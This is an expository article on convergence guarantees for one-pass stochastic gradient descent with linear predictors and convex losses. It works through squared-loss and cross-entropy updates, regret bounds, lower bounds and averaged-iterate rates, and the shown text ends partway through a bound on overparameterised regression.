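# Convergence guarantees for streaming gradient descent: linear predictors with convex losses, and the open problem of deep networks

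## One pass over the data with a linear predictor and a convex loss

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for fitting a predictive model to data. The model's adjustable numbers are called weights, and a loss function measures how far each prediction is from the correct answer. SGD takes one example, or a small batch, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and goes on to the next example. Variants of this procedure train both neural networks and much simpler models. For the simpler models, mathematicians can prove how close SGD gets to the best possible model after a given number of examples. Such a theorem is called a convergence guarantee.

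Streaming SGD (also called one-pass, single-pass or online SGD) is the easiest version to analyse. Examples $(x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2),\dots$ arrive one at a time as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the features, and $y_t$ is the target. The algorithm holds a weight vector $w_t$, uses each new example for one update, and then discards it, so it needs very little memory. Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass*, sought an algorithm of this kind, with one pass, running time proportional to the amount of data, and storage proportional to the size of a single example.

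A finite dataset fits the streaming setting if the algorithm reads it once, in an order that does not depend on its contents. The experiments in *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) include such a run on a public set of 581,012 forest-cover records, which gives 2,269 updates with batches of 256. Practitioners often make more passes, either in the same order or after a reshuffle, and some draw records at random with replacement. *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (2023) treats the single pass as the reference point for all these variants because its running time equals the amount of data.

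### The updates for two losses

A linear predictor outputs the inner product $z = w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. It needs to be linear only in the weights, so the features $x_i$ can be any fixed functions of the raw input, including squares and products.

Because the loss depends on the weights only through $z$, the chain rule gives its gradient as $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x$: a single number times the input. For the squared loss $\ell = \tfrac12(z-y)^2$ that number is $z-y$, so with step size $\eta$ the update is

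$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(w_t\cdot x_t - y_t)\,x_t .$$

With $w=(0,1)$, $x=(1,2)$, $y=3$ and $\eta=0.1$, the prediction is 2, the error is $-1$, and the gradient is $(-1,-2)$. The new weights are $(0.1,\,1.2)$, which predict 2.5 on the same input, halving the error. In general, one step multiplies the error on its own example by $1-\eta\|x\|^2$, which here is $1-0.1\cdot 5=0.5$. A step size above 0.4 would make that error larger, and similar limits on $\eta$ appear throughout the theory.

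Cross-entropy is the usual loss when the target is a category. With two classes, $y$ is 0 or 1, and the model turns its score $z$ into a probability for class 1, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class, which equals $\log(1+e^{z}) - yz$. Its derivative in $z$ is $e^z/(1+e^z) - y$, or $p-y$. Suppose the weights, input and step size are the same as before and the correct label is 0. The score is 2, so $p=0.88$, the gradient is $0.88\cdot(1,2)$, and the weights move to about $(-0.088,\,0.824)$. The score drops to 1.56 and $p$ to 0.83, and the loss falls from 2.13 to 1.75.

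With $K$ classes there is one weight vector $w_k$ per class and one score $z_k=w_k\cdot x$. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss is $\log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$, where $y$ now names the correct class, and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_{w_k}\ell = (p_k - \mathbb 1\{k=y\})\,x ,$$

where the indicator is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three classes, all weights start at zero, the second class is correct, $x=(1,2)$ and $\eta=0.3$. Every class starts with probability $1/3$, so the three gradients are $\tfrac13x$, $-\tfrac23x$ and $\tfrac13x$. After the step the weight vectors are $(-0.1,-0.2)$, $(0.2,0.4)$ and $(-0.1,-0.2)$, the scores are $-0.5$, $1$ and $-0.5$, and the correct class has probability 0.69.

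All three gradients have the same form, which *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes for the multi-class case as prediction minus label, times the input feature. With two classes, the cross-entropy error is a probability minus a 0 or 1, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the gradient is never longer than the input. The error under squared loss can be arbitrarily large.

The SGD update dates back to Robbins and Monro (1951), who sought the level $x$ at which an increasing function $M(x)$ equals a given value $\alpha$, when each experiment returns only a noisy reading $y_n$ of $M(x_n)$. One of their applications was testing where each trial yields only a response or no response. Their rule in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* was $x_{n+1}-x_n = a_n(\alpha - y_n)$, with steps $a_n$ shrinking like $1/n$, and they proved that the expected squared distance to the solution goes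 to zero. When $\alpha=0$ and $M$ is the gradient of a convex loss, this rule is SGD. They did not claim that the method was efficient. Ruppert (1988) and Polyak and Juditsky (1992) later achieved efficiency by letting the steps shrink more slowly than $1/n$ and using the averaged iterate, the mean of the weight vectors visited along the way, as the final predictor. In the limit of many examples, its error has the same variance as that of the predictor that minimises the average loss over the entire stored dataset. Frostig and colleagues pointed out that these results do not show how many examples it takes to reach this limiting behaviour.

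### Risk on examples not yet seen

The quantity that SGD should drive down is the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh example:

$$R(w) = \mathbb E\big[\ell(w\cdot x,\,y)\big].$$

The population risk usually cannot reach zero. If the target is $w^*\cdot x$ plus independent noise of variance 1, even the perfect weights $w^*$ have a squared-loss risk of $\tfrac12$. Theorems therefore bound the excess risk, $R(w)-R(w^*)$, where $w^*$ now denotes the weights with the lowest population risk in the class of predictors under study. On real data, $R$ and $w^*$ both depend on an unknown distribution, so an experimenter can estimate the risk on held-out examples but cannot measure the excess risk directly, which is much of the reason for wanting a theorem.

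Streaming matters for the proofs because it makes each new example independent of the current weights. The weights $w_t$ depend only on earlier examples, so the average of the next gradient over the draw of $(x_t,y_t)$ is exactly $\nabla R(w_t)$. Each update is therefore a noisy but unbiased gradient step on the population risk, even though no one can compute that risk. As Chewi (2026) points out in *Lectures on Optimization*, the argument allows each example to be used only once, so $n$ examples allow at most $n$ updates. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the example, and the gradient is an unbiased estimate only of the gradient of the loss on the stored data.

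### Convex, smooth, strongly convex

A function $f$ is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two points is at most the average of its values there, and likewise for every other weighted average. For a differentiable function this is the same as lying above every tangent plane:

$$f(v) \ge f(w) + \nabla f(w)\cdot(v-w)\quad\text{for all } v,w.$$

If the gradient of a convex function $f$ is zero at $w$, the inequality becomes $f(v)\ge f(w)$ for every $v$, so $w$ is a global minimum. A local condition therefore guarantees global optimality, and the convex theory relies on this fact.

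The other two conditions bound the function's curvature. A function is smooth with constant $L$ if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and strongly convex with constant $\mu>0$ if it curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction. If a convex function has second derivatives, the eigenvalues of its Hessian (the matrix of those derivatives) are its curvatures along the principal directions. These eigenvalues are always at least zero, at most $L$ if the function is smooth, and at least $\mu$ if it is strongly convex. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimum.

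For a linear predictor the Hessian has a simple form. Differentiate the gradient $\ell'(w\cdot x)\,x$ once more in $w$, where the primes denote derivatives of the loss in the output $z$, and take the expectation:

$$\nabla^2R(w) = \mathbb E\big[\ell''(w\cdot x,\,y)\;x x^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

Here $xx^{\mathsf T}$ is the $d\times d$ matrix with entries $x_ix_j$. The curvature along any direction $v$ is $\mathbb E[\ell''\,(v\cdot x)^2]$. The square is never negative, and neither is $\ell''$ if the loss is convex in the output. So a convex loss of a linear output is convex in the weights for any data distribution.

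For squared loss $\ell''=1$, and the Hessian is the constant matrix $\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}]$. Suppose the inputs $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$ are equally likely. Then

$$\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}] = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2.62 and 0.38, so $L=2.62$ and $\mu=0.38$. Remove the second input and the smaller eigenvalue becomes zero: adding $(2,-1)$ to the weights changes no prediction, and a whole line of weight vectors is equally good. A single example always leaves such flat directions once $d>1$, so strong convexity can come only from the average over the distribution. Frostig and colleagues place their assumptions accordingly, with smoothness required of each example's loss and strong convexity only of the population risk.

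Binary cross-entropy has $\ell''=p(1-p)\le\tfrac14$, so the risk is smooth whenever the inputs are bounded, with a smoothness constant at most a quarter of that for squared loss. But the curvature shrinks toward zero as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, from 0.105 at a score of 2 to about 0.00005 at a score of 10. The risk is therefore not strongly convex over the whole weight space for any fixed $\mu>0$, even when the inputs cover every direction, and this causes much of the difficulty with cross-entropy.

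In the multi-class case, *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) gives the Hessian on one example as $(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T})\otimes xx^{\mathsf T}$, where $\otimes$ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. If a change of weights shifts the class scores by $u_1,\dots,u_K$, the curvature along it is $\sum_k p_ku_k^2-(\sum_k p_ku_k)^2$, which is the variance of $u$ under the model's class probabilities and so is never negative. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) shows that no eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T}$ exceeds $\max_i 2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $\tfrac12$. Strong convexity also fails here because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

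### Deep networks, and three meanings of "converges"

A deep network chains several linear maps, each given by a matrix of weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$ to each entry between one map and the next. Weights from different layers multiply each other, so the output is not linear in the weights. For example, with one input $x$, two layers with single weights $a$ and $b$, and no nonlinearity, the output is $abx$, and doubling both weights quadruples it. The Hessian formula above therefore no longer holds, and the loss may not be convex in the weights, even though it is convex in the output.

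The weakest kind of convergence guarantee is that the weights approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. For a convex risk this is nearly as strong a guarantee as one could want, because the tangent inequality gives $R(w)-R(w^*)\le\|\nabla R(w)\|\,\|w-w^*\|$. A small gradient at a moderate distance from $w^*$ therefore means a small excess risk. Without convexity, this may not hold. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate this with $x^2-y^2$, whose gradient vanishes at the origin although a step along $y$ in either direction decreases the function.

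Another kind of theorem guarantees that the algorithm reaches the lowest training loss any weights can achieve. The training loss, also known as the empirical risk, is the average loss over the examples in hand. Users of a model care about low error on new data, meaning a small excess risk, which this guarantee does not cover.

Even in convex problems, training loss can be a poor guide to error on new data. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) studies SGD with the step size that is optimal for a single pass. After that pass, the excess risk is as small as any method can guarantee in the worst case, but the paper constructs problems on which the training loss on the same examples is still far from its minimum. It also constructs problems on which a second pass with the same step size raises the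 excess risk to a constant that does not shrink however large the dataset is. These are worst cases with non-smooth losses and over five hundred dimensions per training example, and the paper leaves open whether anything similar can happen to linear predictors with small weights. Still, a proof about training loss does not by itself guarantee anything about new data, and the useful proofs for one-pass SGD bound the population risk directly.

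For both linear predictors and deep networks, the questions are which of three results has been proved (a vanishing gradient, the lowest training loss, or low error on new data), what the proof assumes about the data, the step size and the model, and how many examples the result requires.

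## What convexity alone guarantees

When the loss is convex, a short calculation bounds the excess risk of streaming SGD after $n$ examples. It follows the squared distance from the current weights to the best predictor. Write $\ell_t(w)$ for the loss of weights $w$ on example $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient of $\ell_t$ at the current weights $w_t$, and $\|\cdot\|$ for the length of a vector. The calculation has four premises:

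1. Every $\ell_t$ is convex in the weights.
2. No gradient is longer than some number $G$, so $\|g_t\|\le G$ at every step.
3. Some weight vector $w^*$ attains the lowest population risk, and it lies at a finite distance $D$ from the starting weights $w_1$.
4. Each example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and SGD uses it once.

The update is $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t$. Expanding the square gives

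$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2=\|w_t-w^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Convexity controls the middle term. The tangent at $w_t$ lies below the loss at $w^*$, which rearranges to $g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)\ge \ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)$. So if the current weights do worse on this example than $w^*$ does, the step points partly toward $w^*$, and the larger the gap in loss, the stronger the pull. The last term is at most $\eta^2G^2$. Substituting both and dividing by $2\eta$ gives

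$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)\le\frac{\|w_t-w^*\|^2-\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

Now add these inequalities for $t=1,\dots,n$. Every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last survive. The first is $D^2$. The last has a minus sign, and dropping it only loosens the bound:

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(w^*)\big)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta nG^2}{2}.$$

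Since each example is new to the current weights, the expected value of $\ell_t(w_t)$ equals that of $R(w_t)$. Dividing by $n$ therefore bounds the average population risk of the weights visited along the way. By convexity again, the risk of the averaged iterate $\bar w$ is no higher than that average, and so

$$\mathbb E[R(\bar w)]-R(w^*)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta n}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

As the step size $\eta$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. They are equal at $\eta=D/(G\sqrt n)$, where the bound is $DG/\sqrt n$. With $D=G=1$, reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 10,000 examples and reducing it to 0.001 takes 1,000,000, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as much data.

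The best step size depends on $D$, which is not known in advance. If $\eta$ is $c$ times too large or too small, the bound grows by a factor of $(c+1/c)/2$, which is about 5 for a tenfold mistake. Bach (2013), in *Adaptivity of Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent to Local Strong Convexity*, proves the same bound and then uses $\eta=1/(2G^2\sqrt n)$, which doesn't require knowing $D$. The resulting bound is $(G^2D^2+\tfrac14)/\sqrt n$, which is quadratic in $D$ instead of linear. The number of features doesn't appear in these formulas, but Bach notes that $G^2D^2$ typically grows in proportion to it. With the best step size, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given error then grows in proportion too.

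### What each premise does

The proof uses convexity twice. First, convexity bounds the loss gap by the inner product, which requires the inequality to hold only between the current weights and $w^*$, not between every pair of points. Second, it bounds the risk of the averaged iterate by the average risk of the iterates. An algorithm can avoid this second use by outputting one of the $n$ iterates uniformly at random, because the expected risk of that iterate equals the average.

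The proof uses the bound on gradients once, to limit how far a single step can overshoot. Binary cross-entropy has bounded gradients whenever the inputs are bounded, but squared loss does not. One remedy is to keep the weights in a bounded convex region by moving them to the nearest point in it after each step. This projection never increases the distance to a point inside the region, so the same proof works. Bach objects that any bound on the region available in machine learning would be loose and would hurt performance in practice.

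Smoothness offers a way round without a region. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows that a loss which is $L$-smooth and never negative has a squared gradient length of at most $2L$ times the loss itself. The overshoot therefore shrinks as the predictions improve. Substituting this for $G^2$, with $\eta\le 1/(2L)$, turns the bound into

$$\mathbb E[R(\bar w)]-R(w^*)\le\frac{D^2}{\eta n}+2\eta L\,R(w^*).$$

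If some predictor fits every example perfectly, $R(w^*)=0$ and the second term vanishes. With $D=L=1$ and $\eta=\tfrac12$, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 200 examples instead of 10,000. If the targets are noisy, the $1/\sqrt n$ rate returns. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rate as $1/n+\sigma_*/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_*^2$ is the mean squared length of the gradient at $w^*$. It proves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the last weights SGD visits. Earlier proofs of this rate for general smooth losses covered only the average of the weights.

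The finite minimiser enters only as the distance $D$. Nothing in the algebra requires $w^*$ to be the best predictor, though, and any fixed weight vector $u$ can take its place. Orabona uses this freedom for cross-entropy on two classes that a hyperplane separates perfectly. There the risk approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so $D$ is infinite and the original bound is empty. Starting from zero, with inputs of length at most 1 and $\eta=1/\sqrt n$, the substitute bound is

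$$\mathbb E[R(\bar w)]\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}+\min_u\Big(R(u)+\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\sqrt n}\Big),$$

which remains meaningful, because some $u$ of moderate length already has a small risk.

### Regret: the same proof for any sequence of losses

Independence enters later than the other premises. Up to the sum over $n$ steps, the proof never mentions a distribution. The sum is equally valid if an adversary chooses each convex loss after seeing the current weights, as long as the gradients stay within $G$. The theory of online learning is about this setting, and it measures an algorithm by its regret against a fixed predictor $u$:

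$$\mathrm{Regret}_n(u)=\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_t(u).$$

With the best step size, the regret is at most $DG\sqrt n$, where $D$ is now the distance from $w_1$ to $u$. The regret per example goes to zero, so in the long run the algorithm predicts nearly as well as the best fixed predictor chosen in hindsight.

Small steps are essential here. Orabona gives an example with a single weight $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ and losses $z_tw$, where the slopes $z_t$ are $-0.5, 1, -1, 1, -1,\dots$. An algorithm that always plays the weight with the lowest total loss so far jumps between $1$ and $-1$ and loses 1 in every round after the first. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 10,000, while the constant weight 0 loses nothing. Gradient descent from 0 with $\eta=0.01$ alternates between $0.005$ and $-0.005$ and loses about 50, within the guaranteed bound of 100.

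When $n$ is unknown, the adversarial guarantee is more fragile than the one for independent draws. A step size that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ is the natural choice, but with changing steps the distances no longer cancel exactly, and the proof needs a bounded region. Orabona shows that, without projection, a sequence whose losses slope one way for the first half and the other way for the second forces a regret of order $n^{3/2}$, so even the average regret grows. Bach mentions a simple alternative for the streaming case, which is to keep the step constant for a stretch, then double the length of the stretch and reduce the step to match.

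Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into a bound on the excess population risk. If an online algorithm runs on $n$ independent draws and its weights are averaged, the expected excess risk of the average is at most the expected regret divided by $n$. The proof is the last part of the calculation above. Each example is independent of the weights it is evaluated on, so the expected loss equals the expected risk, and by convexity the risk of the averaged weights is at most the average of their risks. The algorithm can be anything that takes in gradients and returns the next weights, and *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) treats it as a black box in this way. An analysis designed for adversarial data therefore carries over to independent data with no loss in the rate.

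These bounds hold on average over the random draw of the data. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona also proves that in a single run, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average risk of the iterates exceeds the bound by at most $2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. At 95% confidence and $n=10{,}000$, this term is 0.054, more than five times the 0.01 in the earlier example.

### When the best predictor drifts

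If the data change over time, a fixed comparator may be a poor standard. Dynamic regret compares $w_t$ with a vector $u_t$ that can change at each step. The difficulty of keeping this regret small depends on the path length $P=\sum_{t\ge2}\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|$, the total distance the comparator moves. If the best predictor changes $m$ times and stays within a region of diameter $D$, its path length is at most $mD$.

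The distance proof needs one change. Each time the comparator moves, the leftover distances no longer cancel, and within a region of diameter $D$ the mismatch adds at most $D\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|/\eta$. The total is

$$\frac{D^2+2DP}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta nG^2}{2}.$$

The usual step $\eta=D/(G\sqrt n)$ gives a dynamic regret bound of $(D+P)G\sqrt n$, which is useful only if $P$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. A step tuned to the path length gives $G\sqrt{n(D^2+2DP)}$, which is useful as long as $P$ grows more slowly than $n$. For example, with $D=G=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $P=100$, the usual step of 0.01 gives an average regret bound of 1.01. That bound is uninformative because the losses of any two weight vectors in the region differ by at most 1. The tuned step of 0.14 lowers the bound to 0.14.

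Nobody knows the path length beforehand either. ADER, an algorithm Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, runs several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the last, and weights each copy by its past performance. For 10,000 examples, ten copies are enough, and the guarantee in the example becomes about 0.23. The guarantee's dependence on the path length is the best possible for bounded regions. All these results concern losses already incurred. Online-to-batch conversion does not apply, because without a fixed distribution there is no single population risk to bound.

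### Lower bounds, and what strong convexity adds

No algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $1/\sqrt n$ from convexity and bounded gradients alone. Suppose a single weight $w$ ranges over an interval of length $D$, and each example's loss is $Gw$ or $-Gw$, decided by a coin that favors one side with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. The population risk is then a line with slope $\pm 2\varepsilon G$, and choosing the wrong end of the interval gives an excess risk of $2\varepsilon GD$. Detecting which side the coin favors takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips, so a bias of about $1/\sqrt n$ cannot be detected reliably after $n$ flips. Any algorithm therefore has expected excess risk of order $DG/\sqrt n$ for at least one of the two possible coins.

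Orabona uses losses set by fair coin flips to derive a lower bound on regret of about $0.35\,DG\sqrt n$ for a region of diameter $D$, which is within a factor of three of what gradient descent achieves. In *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010) prove tight lower bounds on how many noisy answers about the function an algorithm must request for several classes of convex problems.

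The coin example works because the risk is a straight line. If the population risk is strongly convex with constant $\mu$, the tangent inequality gains a term:

$$\nabla R(w_t)\cdot(w_t-w^*)\ge R(w_t)-R(w^*)+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w_t-w^*\|^2 .$$

With steps $\eta_t=1/(\mu t)$, the extra term exactly cancels the mismatch between successive distances, including the $D^2$ term. Only the overshoot terms remain, and they add up to at most $\frac{G^2}{2\mu}(1+\ln n)$. Dividing by $n$ gives an excess risk of order $\ln n/(\mu n)$. Steps of $2/(\mu(t+1))$, with later iterates weighted more heavily in the average, remove the logarithm and give an excess risk of at most $2G^2/(\mu(n+1))$. For independent draws, it is enough that the population risk is strongly convex. For an arbitrary sequence, every individual loss must be strongly convex, which is never true of an unregularised linear predictor with more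 than one feature. The gradients of strongly convex functions also grow without limit, so the bound $G$ again requires a bounded region.

With $G=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, reaching an error of 0.01 now takes about 2,000 examples, and reaching 0.001 takes about 20,000. Bach notes that the rate $1/(\mu n)$ is optimal for its class, citing Agarwal and colleagues and earlier work by Nemirovski and Yudin.

The strongly convex bound is weak when $\mu$ is small. Under squared loss with inputs of length at most 1, $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}]$. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so with $d$ features $\mu$ is at most $1/d$. With 10,000 features $\mu$ is at most 0.0001, which it reaches only if the data are spread evenly in all directions. The strongly convex bound then needs 2,000,000 examples to guarantee an error of 0.01, against 10,000 for the plain bound with $D=G=1$,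 and it becomes the tighter of the two only after 400 million. Correlation lowers $\mu$ further. With only two features, each with mean square $\tfrac12$, a correlation of 0.999 reduces $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.0005. Bach and Moulines (2013), in *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)*, conclude that $\mu$ is zero or nearly so in typical high-dimensional problems, and in any case below the order of $1/\sqrt n$, where the plain bound is better.

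Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss makes the objective strongly convex, but it also moves the minimum. Starting from zero weights, this shift can raise the risk by up to $\mu D^2/2$. Choosing $\mu$ to minimize the sum of this increase and $2G^2/(\mu n)$, and ignoring the penalty's own contribution to the gradient, gives a total of $2DG/\sqrt n$, twice the bound from convexity alone. For squared loss, Bach and Moulines avoid the dependence on $\mu$ and prove a $1/n$ rate for averaged SGD with a constant step size.

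## Sharper guarantees for the squared loss

The squared loss allows a rate of $1/n$ because its gradient is linear in the weights. We can therefore follow the error exactly from the first example to the last, whereas the proof for a general convex loss has to bound every step by an inequality.

Let $H=\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}]$ be the Hessian of the population risk, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and let $\delta_t=w_t-w^*$ be the error in the weights. The excess risk of $w_t$ is $\tfrac12\,\delta_t^{\mathsf T}H\delta_t$, so an error along an eigenvector of $H$ matters in proportion to its eigenvalue. Let $\xi_t=y_t-w^*\cdot x_t$ be the noise, the part of the target that even the best weights miss. With these symbols the SGD update becomes

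$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta\,x_tx_t^{\mathsf T})\,\delta_t+\eta\,\xi_t\,x_t .$$

### The starting point and the noise

Because this recursion is linear, the error of SGD is the sum of the errors of two hypothetical runs on the same inputs. The first run starts at $w_1$ and uses noiseless targets, and its error is called the bias. The second starts at the best weights $w^*$ and uses the noisy targets, and its error is called the variance.

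The expected value of the bias along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$, 0.5% of the starting error remains after 50 steps if $\lambda=1$, but 99.5% remains if $\lambda=0.001$.

The variance starts at zero, grows, and levels off once each step removes as much of the old noise as it adds of the new. Suppose that all inputs have the same length $r$ and that the noise is independent of the input, with variance $\sigma^2$. The excess risk then levels off at

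$$\frac{\eta r^2\sigma^2}{2\,(2-\eta r^2)} .$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=1/(4r^2)$ this is 0.071, and more data does not lower it. *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent* (Bach, 2026) describes the same two phases for a simpler model of the noise. The weights first approach $w^*$ as gradient descent would, then fluctuate around it with a variance roughly proportional to the step size.

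The recursion also limits the step size. Without noise, and again with inputs of length $r$, one update lowers the expected squared distance to $w^*$ by $\eta(2-\eta r^2)\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, so the weights approach $w^*$ only if $\eta<2/r^2$. Since the mean squared length of the inputs equals $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the sum of the eigenvalues of $H$, this limit is $2/\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Gradient descent on the full population risk needs only $\eta<2/\lambda_1$.

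The two limits can differ by a factor as large as the number of features. With 100 features and inputs of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, every eigenvalue is 0.01, so gradient descent tolerates steps up to 200 and SGD only steps up to 2. The full gradient averages over all inputs, which leaves a hundredth of the total curvature in any one direction. A single example has all its curvature along its own direction, so a step above 2 overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct.

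Increasing the batch size gradually closes the gap. According to *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (Chen, Ding and Fang, 2026), using batches of $B$ examples replaces $r^2$ with $(r^2+(B-1)\lambda_1)/B$. With 100 examples per batch, the limit in this example rises from 2 to about 100.

### Why the average lands on the optimum

The last weights of a constant-step run keep fluctuating, but their average does not. To see why, split each gradient into its expected value $H\delta_t$ and a remainder $\zeta_t$ with mean zero, and add up all $n$ updates. The left side telescopes, and dividing by $\eta n$ gives an exact identity for the averaged iterate $\bar w$:

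$$H(\bar w-w^*)=\frac{w_1-w_{n+1}}{\eta n}-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\zeta_t .$$

The first term on the right shrinks like $1/n$, since the weights stay within a bounded distance of $w^*$. The second is an average of $n$ terms with mean zero, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Because the excess risk is quadratic, the second term's contribution to it shrinks like $1/n$. If $\zeta_t$ consisted only of label noise, that contribution would be $\sigma^2d/(2n)$, where $d$ is the number of features, whatever the step size and eigenvalues. The randomness of the inputs adds at most about 14% in the equal-length example with $\eta=1/(4r^2)$.

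The left side of the identity relies on the gradient being linear in the weights, so that the average of the gradients equals the gradient at the average weights. With cross-entropy the two differ, and the averaged weights settle slightly away from $w^*$.

Bach and Moulines turned this into a guarantee for any finite $n$. With the constant step $\eta=1/(4r^2)$,

$$\mathbb E[R(\bar w)]-R(w^*)\le\frac2n\big(\sigma\sqrt d+rD\big)^2 .$$

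As before, $D$ is the distance from $w_1$ to $w^*$. The number $r$ satisfies $\mathbb E[\|x\|^2xx^{\mathsf T}]\preceq r^2H$, where $A\preceq B$ means that $v^{\mathsf T}Av\le v^{\mathsf T}Bv$ for every vector $v$. If the inputs have bounded length, $r$ can be any upper bound on that length. Gaussian inputs also satisfy the condition, although their length is unbounded. The noise level $\sigma$ satisfies $\mathbb E[\xi^2xx^{\mathsf T}]\preceq\sigma^2H$. If the noise is independent of the input, $\sigma^2$ is its variance. The true relation between input and target need not be linear.

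The theorem does not involve a lower bound on the eigenvalues of $H$, so it does not need strong convexity, and correlation between features does not weaken it as long as $D$ stays the same. It also does not contradict the $1/\sqrt n$ lower bound, because the hard cases for that bound are linear losses.

With $d=100$, $\sigma=1$, $rD=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, the bound is 0.008. The best possible leading term is $\sigma^2d/(2n)=0.0005$. The benchmark of Frostig and colleagues, the limiting excess risk of the predictor that minimises the average loss on all the stored data, has the same value here. The bound is sixteen times larger, with a factor of four from the step size in the theorem and another four from the starting distance. The starting distance contributes the same share of this bound for every $n$, although the identity above suggests that its effect should eventually fade like $1/n^2$.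 Frostig and colleagues credit Dieuleveut, Défossez and Bach with proving that faster decay.

The theorem holds on average over the draw of the data. For single runs, Bach and Moulines prove a bound that grows as a power of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the bound fails. The exponent is proportional to the step size. At the largest step size their result allows, lowering $p$ from 5% to 1% makes the bound 5 times larger, compared with 2.2 times larger at half that step size.

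### More features than examples

When $d$ exceeds $n$, the term $\sigma^2d/(2n)$ is larger than $\sigma^2/2$, the risk from noise alone, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Yet models with more weights than examples often predict well. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain how this can happen in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*. Their bound replaces the number of features with a count of the directions along which SGD has had time to move.

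After $n$ steps, a fraction of about $e^{-\eta\lambda n}$ of the starting error remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The dividing line is at $\lambda=1/(\eta n)$. Well above it, the weights have reached the neighbourhood of $w^*$ and have also absorbed their full share of noise. Well below it, they have barely moved. The effective dimension $k^*$ is the number of eigenvalues that are at least $1/(\eta n)$. Let $b_i$ be the starting error along the $i$-th eigenvector. The bias is then governed by

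$$\mathcal B=\frac{1}{\eta^2n^2}\sum_{i\le k^*}\frac{b_i^2}{\lambda_i}+\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_ib_i^2 ,$$

and the variance by

$$\mathcal V=\frac{k^*}{n}+\eta^2n\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i^2 .$$

Each of the $k^*$ large directions contributes $1/n$ to $\mathcal V$, as every feature does in the classical formula. A small direction contributes $(\eta n\lambda_i)^2/n$, which is less than $1/n$ and falls quickly as $\lambda_i$ shrinks.

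The theorem of Zou and colleagues requires $\eta<1/(\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(H))$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that limits how heavy the tails of the inputs are and equals 3 for Gaussian inputs. The excess risk of the averaged iterate is then at most

$$2\mathcal B+\frac{2(\sigma^2+S)}{1-\eta\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}\,\mathcal V,\qquad S=\frac{2\alpha}{\eta n}\sum_{i\le k^*}b_i^2+2\alpha\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_ib_i^2 .$$

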